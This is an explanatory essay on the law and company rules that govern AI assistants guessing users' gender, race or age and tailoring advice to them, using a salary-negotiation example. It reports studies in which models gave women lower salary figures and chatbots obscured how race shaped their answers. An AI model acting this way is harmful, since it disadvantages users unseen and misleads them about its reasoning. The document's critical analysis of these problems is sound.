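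The UK's Equality Act 2010 applies to both free and paid services for the public, and covers more traits than the EU's rules on services do. It would suit AI assistants well, except that it exempts "content services", a category Parliament borrowed from communications law to protect television, radio and online distribution. A provider could argue that its assistant is exempt because it supplies content over a network. That reading would also exempt many ordinary online services, so a court would have good reason to resist it.

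No general federal law in the United States bans sex discrimination in consumer services. Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion and national origin, and applies to places of public accommodation, such as hotels, restaurants and theatres. In *Noah v. AOL Time Warner* (2003), a federal court in Virginia held that an online chat room was not such a place. The Americans with Disabilities Act uses a similar phrase, and courts disagree about whether it includes online services. In 2012, a federal court in Massachusetts applied the Act to Netflix, which had no premises for customers to visit. In *Robles v. Domino's* (2019), a federal appeals court applied it to a pizza chain's website and app, but on the narrower ground that they connected customers to physical restaurants.

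Another federal law, Section 1981, gives everyone the same right to make and enjoy contracts regardless of race, and it applies even when no physical place is involved. A paying subscriber who received worse answers because of her race might be able to sue under it, but she would have to prove that the discrimination was intentional. The law does not cover sex discrimination.

California offers the salary seeker her best chance. The Unruh Act applies to business establishments "of every kind whatsoever", and the traits it protects include sex and primary language. In *White v. Square* (2019), the state's supreme court let someone sue an online payments company after reading its terms, even though he had not signed up. Courts can award at least $4,000 for each violation. But *Harris v. Capital Growth* (1991) generally limits the Act to intentional discrimination, so the missing articles would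 probably not support a claim, and a claim based on the pronoun would depend on the unsettled question of what a model's provider intends.

Two later decisions suggest how California courts might treat software. In *Candelore v. Tinder* (2018), the dating app charged users aged 30 and over $19.99 a month for its premium service and younger users $9.99 or $14.99. Tinder said younger people had less money. The Court of Appeal replied that this might be true on average but did not justify charging an individual more because of age. In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), a 48-year-old woman said the platform had withheld life insurance ads from her because of her age and sex, partly through its own delivery algorithm. The court allowed her case to proceed. Tinder and Facebook knew their users' stated ages, whereas an assistant might only be guessing a user's traits. For sex or race, the Act's wording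 on perception would cover such a guess.

### Credit and housing

Laws for specific sectors cover fewer situations, but some apply more directly to what a company says. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in every aspect of a credit transaction. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists the protected traits as race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, and income from public assistance. The Act's implementing rules also cover businesses that regularly refer people to lenders, which could include an app that recommends loans.

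Those rules also forbid statements that would discourage a reasonable person, on a prohibited basis, from applying for credit, so a lender's chatbot could break the law through its choice of words alone. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* explains that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) narrowed this ban in 2026, partly in response to a 2024 appeals court decision that had applied it to statements made before any application. Subtle differences in tone are now less likely to violate the ban.

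The Fair Housing Act bans statements about a sale or rental that indicate a preference based on race, sex, religion and certain other traits. It also bans steering, such as when an estate agent shows Black and white buyers homes in different areas. If a property site's assistant inferred race from a user's dialect and suggested neighbourhoods on that basis, it would be doing much the same thing.

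### What remains of disparate impact in the United States

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". Bradley's *From Order to Regulation* (2026) reports that the order directed agencies to give such cases low priority and directed the attorney general to list regulations for repeal or amendment.

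The credit rules changed most. The CFPB removed disparate impact from them, effective July 21, 2026. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau had already stopped using it in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Relying on such evidence works poorly for language models, which can disadvantage a group without anyone writing down a reason.

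Other agencies have moved in the same direction. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told staff in September 2025 to close complaints that relied only on disparate impact. Wipfli's *Changing disparate impact enforcement creates new compliance challenges for lenders* describes the housing department's February 2026 proposal to withdraw its own rule.

An executive order does not change a statute, though, and Baker Donelson's *Disparate Impact Liability Is Top of Mind* notes that courts have the final say on what each law allows. Congress wrote disparate impact into federal employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act permits disparate-impact claims. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) confirms that the new credit rule leaves that Act unchanged, so people can still bring these claims over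 home loans.

Workers can also sue without the commission's help. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue disparate impact claims against Workday, whose software screened candidates for employers, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent.

States have filled part of the gap. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* gives two examples from 2025: New Jersey adopted its own disparate impact rules, and Massachusetts settled with a student lender over AI models that could have harmed Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. Steptoe concludes that the risk for lenders has moved from federal supervision to states and private lawsuits. None of this helps the salary seeker much, because she is not applying to the assistant for a job, a loan or a home.

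### Colorado's retreat

In 2024, Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law against discrimination by AI systems. It would have required companies that built or used "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, whether intended or not. The law never took effect. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it on April 9, 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. On May 14, the governor signed a replacement that drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

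The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers technology that materially influences decisions about people in areas such as employment, lending, housing and health care. A company that uses this technology must tell people about it and, after an unfavourable decision, explain the technology's role. People can then ask for human review, which the company must provide as far as is commercially reasonable.

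The law mostly does not cover general assistants. It excludes technology that answers consumers' questions in natural language if nobody markets or intends it for these decisions and its usage policy forbids using its output to make them. A provider can therefore help keep its assistant exempt by including that prohibition in its usage policy. The law also excludes advertising and product recommendations. It would apply if an employer bought a tool to set the salary seeker's pay, but it does not apply when she asks a general assistant what salary to request.

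Even where the law applies, its right to correct data does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. A company could argue that "probably a woman" is a prediction and refuse to change it.

The law preserves existing anti-discrimination claims. If an AI tool contributes to unlawful discrimination, courts must divide responsibility between the company that made it and the company that used it, according to their fault. Neither company can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. This is a useful model for assistants because a provider controls the training and a developer controls the instructions.

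Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 he must usually give companies 60 days to fix a violation he considers fixable. The US privacy group EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that individuals cannot sue under the law and that many likely users of such technology are exempt. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complains that companies have too little time to comply. The attorney general has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw notes that this promise is not binding.

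The lawsuit is also still pending. An order by the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gives xAI 28 days to ask for an injunction after the state adopts final rules under either the old law or its replacement. The state held a hearing on draft rules on October 26 and must adopt final rules by January 1. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that the lawsuit could delay the start date.

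### The free-speech objection

The Colorado dispute raises a constitutional problem for any US law about what an assistant tells people. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, explain that xAI argued that the 2024 law compels speech, discriminates by viewpoint and burdens users' speech rights. Many of an assistant's answers are about contested subjects. If a company has to adjust those answers until a regulator no longer sees an unfair pattern, the state could end up deciding what counts as a balanced answer.

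The objection has support in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023). The Supreme Court held that Colorado could not use its anti-discrimination law to make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples, because the sites would be her own speech even though she sold them.

Other decisions support the opposite conclusion. In *Pittsburgh Press* (1973), the Court let a city stop a newspaper from sorting job ads into columns for men and women. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), it explained that Congress can ban employers from discriminating by race, even though the ban would require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign.

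A ban on changing the salary figure because of the user's sex looks more like these two cases. The state would not be choosing the message, because the assistant could suggest $90,000 or $120,000, or advise against negotiating, as long as it would tell a man the same. This argument is weaker for political suggestions or stories, where the words themselves are the product and a regulator would have to judge which differences are harmful. A law limited to measurable disadvantages in areas such as pay, credit and health would be easier to defend.

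Courts also have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that early stage of the case.

In a separate xAI case about a California transparency law, the Knight First Amendment Institute argued that rules requiring companies to disclose information have to meet a lower legal standard. If courts agree, a state might be able to make an assistant's provider publish the results of paired tests even if it could not dictate the assistant's answers.

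The Justice Department also objected to Colorado's 2024 law on equal protection grounds. According to Cooper and colleagues, it argued that liability for disparate impact pushes companies to discriminate, because they would have to distort a model's outputs to even out results between groups. That could happen if a company set quotas for outcomes. But a provider that closed the gap found by Born and colleagues would make its model's outputs depend less on sex, which is hard to describe as discrimination.

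### Looking for discrimination requires data about traits

A provider can find the salary gap without information about real users by inventing candidates, as Born and colleagues did. But invented messages may not resemble real ones, and Tonneau and colleagues showed that the choice of cue can reverse a result. To check whether women actually receive lower figures, the provider has to know or estimate which users are women.

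Estimates distort the result. Suppose half of users are women, a classifier identifies women and men with the same accuracy a, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the advice. Then

measured gap = (2a − 1) × true gap

At 80% accuracy, a true gap of $10,000 looks like $6,000. The provider can correct for this if it knows the classifier's accuracy, but measuring accuracy requires knowing some users' real gender. The last assumption may also fail. If the women the classifier mistakes for men are also the ones the model gives higher figures, the measured gap could be larger than the true one.

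A company in the EU needs only an ordinary legal ground under the GDPR to test for gender bias, but Article 9 restricts use of the data needed to test for bias by ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation. Van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, treats this as a conflict between non-discrimination law and data protection law. The AI Act originally eased this conflict only for providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants.

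The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act as part of the Digital Omnibus, widened the exception. It has been in force since July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A new Article 4a, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), now lets providers and deployers (organizations that use a system) process sensitive data to find and correct bias in other AI systems and models, which can include general-purpose assistants. The bias must be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits.

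The company must meet six conditions. First, other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, must be inadequate for addressing the bias. Second, the company must limit reuse of the sensitive data and protect it with measures such as pseudonymization. It must also control who has access to the data, keep it from other parties, delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, and record why using it was necessary.

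CERRE supported the extension because bias also occurs outside high-risk systems. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities wanted clear limits and robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review.

The conditions protect users, but some make it harder to check for bias. If a test with invented names reveals a gap in treatment, the company may not be allowed to use real data, even though real data might reveal a different gap. The ban on access by other parties seems to keep the data from outside researchers and the affected groups, so the company would largely be checking itself. If it deletes the data after correcting a bias, it may be unable to repeat the test when it updates the model.

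Article 4a also "does not create any obligation" to look for bias in these other systems. A provider could therefore decide not to look, which would leave a user who suspects discrimination with little evidence. But the burden of proof in EU law gives providers some incentive to test, since they may need the results to defend themselves.

### What the law leaves to companies and users

Where these laws apply, a provider cannot choose to give women lower salary figures, even if it believes the figures are realistic or that users prefer them. A user's general consent to personalization does not change this, and neither do the provider's terms of service, because EU countries must make contract terms that breach the sex discrimination directive void or open to challenge. A woman can still ask the assistant to consider her gender, for example to learn how other women have handled pay negotiations,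 because help that she requested is not worse treatment.

Companies can decide how their assistants respond to traits that equality law does not protect. Income and education are generally unprotected, so an assistant can often lawfully give simpler or less ambitious advice to someone who seems poor, unless this practice also disadvantages a protected group without justification.

Discrimination law also mostly doesn't cover differences in treatment that leave no one clearly worse off. A user who gets Asian restaurant suggestions because of her name may find them insulting, but she would struggle to show that they are worse than the Italian ones someone else got. Guessing a user's identity or storing that guess is usually not discrimination either if it never affects how the company treats her.

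Whether it is lawful to give the salary seeker a lower figure because of a pronoun depends on where she lives. In the EU, she has a good argument that it is unlawful. In California, she has a plausible argument if a court accepts that the provider intended the difference. In a state with no comparable law on consumer services, the provider may be free to decide whether the pronoun affects the figure.

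## How do AI companies decide now?

Where the law leaves AI companies free to choose, they set the rules in their own documents. A behaviour document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, describes how the company wants its model to answer. Privacy policies and product rules cover what the company stores about users and how else it uses the data, such as to choose ads. The behaviour document covers the salary seeker's lower figure. Both that document and the privacy policy cover a saved note that she is probably a woman.

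### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) applies to ChatGPT and to products that developers build on the company's models. It gives every instruction one of five levels of authority, which OpenAI calls the chain of command. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one at the higher level.

| Level | Who sets the rule | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI | Nobody, within a conversation |
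| System | OpenAI | OpenAI, for a particular product or kind of user |
| Developer | The developer, or OpenAI as a default | The developer |
| User | The user, or OpenAI as a default | The developer or the user, by saying so |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as a default | The developer or the user, even without saying so |

OpenAI rewrote much of the document on October 29, 2026, but kept these levels, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes the company's view of each party's role. OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains the models to respect them. Developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within whatever room is left.

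Root rules are mostly prohibitions, for example on helping with weapons of mass destruction. The system level lets OpenAI vary its rules between products and between users, for instance by age. OpenAI prefers to put as many rules as it can at the guideline level to avoid being paternalistic. But "contextual cues, background knowledge, or user history" can override a guideline, even if nobody has asked for a change. An assistant infers a user's identity from the same material, so it can set aside a guideline based on a guess about the user, without the user knowing.

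Under OpenAI's Model Spec, personalization in ChatGPT and the company's other consumer products should never override a rule above the guideline level. This is one of the Spec's "red-line principles". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found those principles unchanged in the new version. In the 2025 version, honesty was a user-level rule, which ranks above a guideline. An assistant that guesses someone is anxious could therefore soften its tone, but it should not mislead them about a test result.

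Developers don't have to follow this principle in their own products, though OpenAI encourages them to. The principle protects the salary seeker in ChatGPT but may not in a careers app that runs on the same model. OpenAI gives developers this freedom because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose customers. That is plausible when users notice the restriction, as when a recipe app won't discuss sport, but a user who can't see that they were given a lower salary figure than others has no reason to switch to a competitor.

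The honesty rule has a similar weakness. In the 2025 version, the assistant must not covertly pursue goals that materially affect its answers without disclosure and consent "at the relevant authority level", and OpenAI lists the developer as one such level. A developer's consent to a hidden adjustment might therefore satisfy the rule even if the user didn't know about it. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit some forms of deception, but they are in a separate document that the model isn't supposed to enforce.

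### A rule against demographic preference

The October 2025 version also had a rule directly relevant to the salary question. Under the heading "Uphold fairness", it barred the assistant from giving preference based on demographic details unless the law or the context required it.

The exception for context is reasonable, since normal haemoglobin ranges differ for women and men. But someone could also use it to argue that realistic salary advice has to reflect what women usually earn. The model has to decide whether the exception covers such a case while it is answering, and no one reviews that decision unless an audit reveals a pattern.

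A written rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 after publishing that version of the Spec. When Tonneau and colleagues tested the model, it gave women better salary answers with one gender cue and men better ones with another. Neither result fits a rule against demographic preference. OpenAI acknowledges in the Spec that its released models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

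According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's explanation of the purpose of root rules in the 2026 version puts more emphasis on preventing violations of applicable law and the exposure of private information. Mowshowitz would have preferred to keep the earlier emphasis on physical harm. A rule tied to applicable law could be the salary seeker's strongest protection in the document, but it would protect them only where sex discrimination law covers an assistant's advice.

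### What the model should do with what it remembers

OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to understand people's intentions and values, so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. A model can hardly do this without forming some picture of the person it is helping. The new version therefore has a section, "Consider context carefully", that covers past conversations, memories, files and the results of searches and other tools.

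KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German account of the Model Spec's section on memory, quotes its basic principle that the model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". The model should weigh the benefit of using a detail against the risk that the detail is out of date, that the model has misread it, or that it will reach the wrong audience. It should not treat a single request as a permanent preference unless the user asks. It should keep what the user said separate from what it inferred, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level.

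These principles address documented failures. Liang and colleagues found that Claude models often turned one emotional conversation into a standing rule for judging the user's work, which the principle about single requests should prevent. Separating stated from inferred facts would help users like those in the experiments by Neplenbroek and colleagues, where models relied on a stereotype instead of the identity the user had stated. But those experiments found the wrong identity in the models' activations, which a written principle affects only if training changes the model accordingly.

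The section also covers contextual integrity, the concern that information appropriate in one setting can be harmful in another. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) gives the example of a user who once told ChatGPT about her pregnancy and now wants a message asking colleagues to change restaurants. The message should not reveal the pregnancy.

In another example, a user who had asked the assistant not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. 日本時事新聞 reports that the Spec treats both placing the order without comment and flatly refusing as violations. The assistant should ask whether the user is making a deliberate exception or would like to wait a little before deciding. The user has the final say but must answer one question first.

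Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new version is that many of its examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations support the same answer. Such examples don't teach the model, or a reader, what to do when considerations conflict. The pregnancy example seems open to this objection, since hardly anyone would want an assistant to announce a pregnancy to a user's colleagues.

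The case would be harder if the same woman asked what salary and benefits to request in a new job. Her pregnancy is relevant to parental leave, which she might forget to ask about, but it is also sensitive, and she may not want it raised in a conversation about her career. If the assistant suggests a more cautious negotiating strategy without saying why, it has made the decision for her. KIberblick reports that the model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, which suggests that it should ask here. Developers and users would have learned more from a worked example of this kind than from the restaurant message.

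The section also seems inconsistent about disclosure. Mowshowitz summarizes it as telling the model to work context in "silently or naturally" where possible. According to KIberblick, however, users should never have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without personalization. OpenAI presumably doesn't mean for the model to meet that standard by hiding the personalization. The model could follow both instructions by silently using trivial details, such as a preferred programming language, and disclosing its use of those that could change important advice. It would then have to recognize which details are important.

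If a user asks how the model used context, the model should answer completely and accurately. Current models may be unable to do this, because the chatbots in the study by Kantharuban and colleagues obscured the influence of race. A provider could show the user which saved notes it gave the model, but showing how the model used the pronoun "she" would require methods researchers are still developing.

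The memory summary that OpenAI shows users doesn't fill this gap, because it may leave out details that could still shape an answer.

### Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgment

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026. It absolutely prohibits a few acts, such as helping to build biological weapons, and otherwise relies on Claude to weigh reasons. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's Model Spec, which he describes as a set of principles and rules of action. He thinks OpenAI's latest revision may have widened the difference.

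The constitution's clearest protection for users is its limits on developers, whom Anthropic calls operators. Operators may restrict what Claude does or give it a different persona, but they may not turn it against users. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should refuse to help with illegal actions against users, including unauthorized data collection, privacy violations and illegal discrimination based on protected characteristics. For example, if the operator of a careers app tells Claude to suggest lower salaries to women where that is illegal, Claude should refuse.

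This protection depends on the law, so it varies by place, and Claude has to decide questions that courts haven't settled. It also applies to operators' instructions, but no one instructed the models in the experiment by Born and colleagues to favour men. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had the largest gap of the four models. The constitution lists equal and fair treatment among the values Claude should weigh, along with privacy, autonomy and people's wellbeing, but a model can't take a bias into account if it fails to detect it.

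The constitution also suggests a way to answer without guessing who is asking. Because Claude usually can't verify a user's identity, it can imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be best for that whole group. For a haemoglobin result, this favours giving both ranges. OpenAI's 2025 Spec has a similar example, in which a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real and the assistant gives an answer that an adult will understand and that won't spoil the story if a child is listening.

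The method works only if the imagined group is chosen well. If Claude imagines everyone with eight years of experience and this job offer, it should give the salary seeker the same figure it would give a man with the same offer. If it instead imagines everyone who would write this way and mention such a reference letter, the group is mostly women writing in a second language, and the model's associations with them can shape the answer again. Even a well-chosen group can include a minority whom the answer serves badly.

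OpenAI's 2025 Spec has a similar difficulty. When a request is ambiguous, the assistant is supposed to assume that the user's goals and preferences resemble those of "an average, reasonable human being". This avoids pointless questions, but an assistant might treat a middle-income European man's preferences as everyone's if he is its default user, as he was for the models Holmov and colleagues tested.

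Relying on the model's judgment has advantages here, since the same trait can be irrelevant to one question and decisive for the next. But it gives outsiders less to check. An auditor can call a salary gap a violation of a rule against demographic preference, but if the standard is that the model should weigh fairness against other values, the company can always reply that the model did so.

### Privacy policies and rules on advertising

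The data rules, by contrast, mostly cover what a company may keep or use, and their categories come from privacy law.

In the part of its privacy policy that covers US states, OpenAI has stated that it does not process sensitive personal data to infer characteristics about a consumer. The wording closely follows the exception in California's privacy law for businesses that aren't trying to infer anything. This commitment does not help the salary seeker, because neither her gender nor the cues in her message are sensitive data under that law, and a model whose answer changes with a pronoun has no purpose in the legal sense.

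The clause is also hard to apply to memory. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to plan meals around dialysis on Tuesdays and Fridays, and the assistant later recommends a hotel near a clinic. The user may well appreciate the recommendation, but the assistant has drawn a conclusion from health data. OpenAI could argue that it was providing a service and not profiling anyone, but the two are hard to distinguish in a product designed to learn about its users.

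Google addresses guesses about users more directly. In January 2026 it launched Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets Gemini draw on a user's Gmail, photos, YouTube activity and searches. The feature is off until the user turns it on. Google wrote at launch that Gemini aims to avoid "proactive assumptions" about sensitive data such as health, but will discuss such data if the user asks. Google also warned that the system can guess wrong. For example, Gemini might see hundreds of photos taken at a golf course and assume the user loves golf, when he goes there because he loves his son, who plays.

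The user can easily correct the golf mistake because the assistant will eventually mention golf. A guess about income from the same photos might only lead the assistant to suggest more expensive hotels, so the user might not notice it. Google's rule describes an aim and covers what Google considers sensitive data, so an occasional assumption about someone's health would not clearly break it.

Since December 16, 2025, Meta has used people's chats with Meta AI to choose the posts and ads they see on its platforms. The change did not initially apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. A chat about hiking can lead to ads for boots. Meta excludes conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs and trade union membership from ad selection. Users can adjust their ad preferences, but Meta did not let them opt out of this use of their chats.

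Meta's list nearly matches the GDPR's list of sensitive data, and also leaves out gender, age and income. It covers topics, which are easier to recognize than indirect clues about a user. A conversation about fasting is about religion if the user mentions Ramadan. A request for meals to eat before dawn could support the same inference, but the software might not recognize it as religious.

OpenAI keeps ads in ChatGPT away from conversations about health, mental health and politics, while Meta restricts which conversations can influence an ad. OpenAI's rule does not by itself settle whether yesterday's conversation about an illness can affect an ad in today's conversation about luggage. Under Meta's rule, an ad for boots could still appear beside a conversation about grief.

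### The guess inside a single answer

These documents protect users best when a guess about a user's identity leaves a record. If a company misstates in its privacy policy what it stores or shares, a regulator can treat the misstatement as a deceptive business practice.

When a model guesses at a user's identity and uses the guess within one answer, the user's main protection is the company's behaviour document. The privacy policy still covers her message as personal data, but it generally does not govern what the model suggests in response. It is harder to hold a company to a behaviour document, because it describes aims that the models do not yet fully meet. The salary seeker therefore has weaker protection against being given a lower figure, which could cost her thousands of dollars, than against a saved note that might never affect her.

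OpenAI's latest revision of the Spec leaves somewhat more to this kind of inference. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company removed most of the detailed guidance on style, explaining that users' preferences will replace it. That makes sense for users who state their preferences, but for everyone else the assistant has to work out from the conversation how long, simple or warm its answers should be. Cues to age, education and first language can affect those choices.

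### The case for leaving it to providers

Providers know things about their assistants that nobody else does. OpenAI could study stereotypes using real ChatGPT prompts and compare its models before and after reinforcement learning. Outside researchers usually have only invented prompts and the released model. Only providers can edit the activations of their closed models.

AI companies can also act quickly. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in June 2025 the company withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. By contrast, Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination never took effect.

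Another advantage of companies deciding is that they can set more detailed rules. A legislature seems unlikely to decide what an assistant should do about a lava cake, and even less likely to update the rule when the product changes. Most questions about inferred identity are this specific. Legislators can ban sex discrimination, but someone still has to work out what the ban means for salary advice, stories, workout plans and gift ideas, and test each one.

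These are strong reasons to think providers are needed to carry out a decision, but they don't show that providers should decide how large a salary gap is acceptable, or whether a more useful answer is worth an unwelcome guess. Similarly, a builder knows more than a tenant about repairing a staircase, but that doesn't entitle the builder to decide how safe it has to be.

### Conflicts of interest

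OpenAI and Meta also have a financial interest in information about users, because both earn money from advertising and knowing more about a user can make an ad more valuable. OpenAI has tried to keep this interest from influencing the assistant's answers. The 2025 Spec bans the model from pursuing revenue for the company. In its example, a user on the free plan mentions that money is tight and asks about upgrading. The assistant should explain that the free plan may still serve them well, using what the user said about their finances for the user's benefit. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the same commitment as optimizing for user benefit rather than revenue or time on the site that doesn't benefit the user.

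That commitment covers what the model writes but not the advertising system, which can draw on the model's personalized responses. The company could profit from what the model inferred even if the model followed the rule perfectly.

Companies face subtler conflicts of interest even without ads. Reducing bias can slightly lower a model's scores on general-knowledge tests, so a company that competes on those scores has a reason to accept more bias. A provider that looks for discrimination may also create evidence for a lawsuit, although in the EU the burden of proof gives it a reason to look anyway. Memory makes a product more useful, but also harder to leave for a competitor that knows nothing about the user. These conflicts don't show that any company has acted in bad faith, but they do give companies reasons to interpret ambiguous evidence in their own favour.

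### Changing the rules alone

OpenAI can change the rules in its Model Spec without the agreement of anyone outside the company. The October 2026 Spec is the eighth version since May 2024, or about one every four months. Frequent revision can be a strength, and OpenAI publishes a list of changes that lets critics such as Mowshowitz compare versions. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed more than 1,000 people about the Spec and adopted some changes as a result.

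In the latest revision, OpenAI moved its rule on limiting and communicating the side effects of the model's actions from the root level, where no user or developer could override it, to the user level, where they can. Mowshowitz regretted the change but reported an assessment by Claude Opus that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do. OpenAI could move a fairness rule in the same way. A developer who had built a careers service assuming the rule was fixed would have to notice the change in the list.

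Providers can also change an assistant without meaning to. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 spent thinking in two of ChatGPT's settings and accidentally did the same in a third. It restored the third setting on February 4, more than three weeks later. The mistake was unrelated to identity, but it affected everyone who used that setting. A provider that can correct a salary gap for all its users can also accidentally introduce a new one for all of them.

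### Who can check?

Outsiders can read the rules much more easily than they can check whether a model follows them. OpenAI may insert system messages that developers cannot see. Its reasoning models can also work through a problem in a hidden chain of thought, which is one of the few places where a model might write down a guess about the user. Users and developers see at most a summary of this text. OpenAI hides the rest because it may contain content that breaks the company's rules and because competitors could benefit from it.

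Researchers can use paired messages despite some of this secrecy because they need only the model's answers. But the models change faster than researchers can publish. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu tested political leanings when ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. Other researchers can repeat the test on a newer model, but they can't tell whether a difference comes from a fix, a side effect of other training or a different system prompt unless the company kept records and shares them.

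Even when a company tests its models well, it alone chooses what to measure. In its study, OpenAI looked for harmful stereotypes and differences in answer quality, so it could have missed a gap between two plausible salary figures. Born and colleagues found such gaps by comparing the numbers, which any of the providers could have done before release.

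## Why is age treated differently from other traits?

OpenAI guesses whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. If the guess is yes, it changes the service and tells the user. This guess comes from a separate program, which makes it easier to audit than one made inside the language model. OpenAI doesn't openly adjust the service this way for gender, ethnicity or schooling. If the practice is acceptable for age, we should be able to use the reason to decide whether a company may treat any other trait the same way.

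### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

ChatGPT can ask for a date of birth, but a 14-year-old can enter a false one. On January 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rolling out a model to estimate whether an account belongs to a minor. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, and patterns of use over time.

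OpenAI gives more detail in its help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, which it updated on October 7, according to IT之家's *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026). The listed signals now include the general topics a user discusses, which the January announcement did not mention. Topics are ambiguous evidence, because someone who asks about algebra every weekday at five could be a 15-year-old, a parent or a tutor.

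OpenAI said in December 2025 that it would default to the under-18 experience when it was not confident about someone's age or had incomplete information. Its help page describes only what happens when ChatGPT predicts that a user may be under 18, so it is unclear how much doubt about a user's age is now enough for OpenAI to apply that default.

The prediction can change, so someone who has used ChatGPT as an adult for months may be moved to the teen version. The account stays active, and OpenAI sends an email and a prompt to verify the user's age. The user can do this through Persona, an outside identity-checking company, with a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate, and stops running age prediction on the account.

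An adult who doesn't want OpenAI to guess their age therefore has to either show another company their face or passport or email OpenAI an objection. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that ChatGPT had put some adults in the teen version, and that they saw the checks needed to get out as an invasion of privacy.

### What changes for a user judged to be a minor

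In December 2025, OpenAI added Under-18 Principles to its Model Spec, covering users aged 13 to 17. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: put teen safety first "even when it may conflict with other goals", encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help, treat teens neither as small children nor as adults, and be transparent. Under the principles, the model should take extra care with subjects such as self-harm, sexual roleplay, drugs, disordered eating and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. If there is imminent danger, it should urge the teenager to contact emergency services.

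OpenAI had already explained in *Building towards age prediction* that it puts teen safety above privacy and freedom when they conflict. Most other rules in the Model Spec leave more decisions to the user.

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI turned these protections into a named product, and *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes what it adds. ChatGPT should not use romantic language with a minor, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. If a student seems to want a finished assignment, it can redirect them to a mode that works through the problem in steps. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts in some high-risk situations, though they can't read the conversations. OpenAI also shows no ads to teen users.

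The teen version does not minimize data in every way. According to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, a feature that lets eligible US teenagers connect Apple Health and medical records is on by default, although connecting records requires separate permission.

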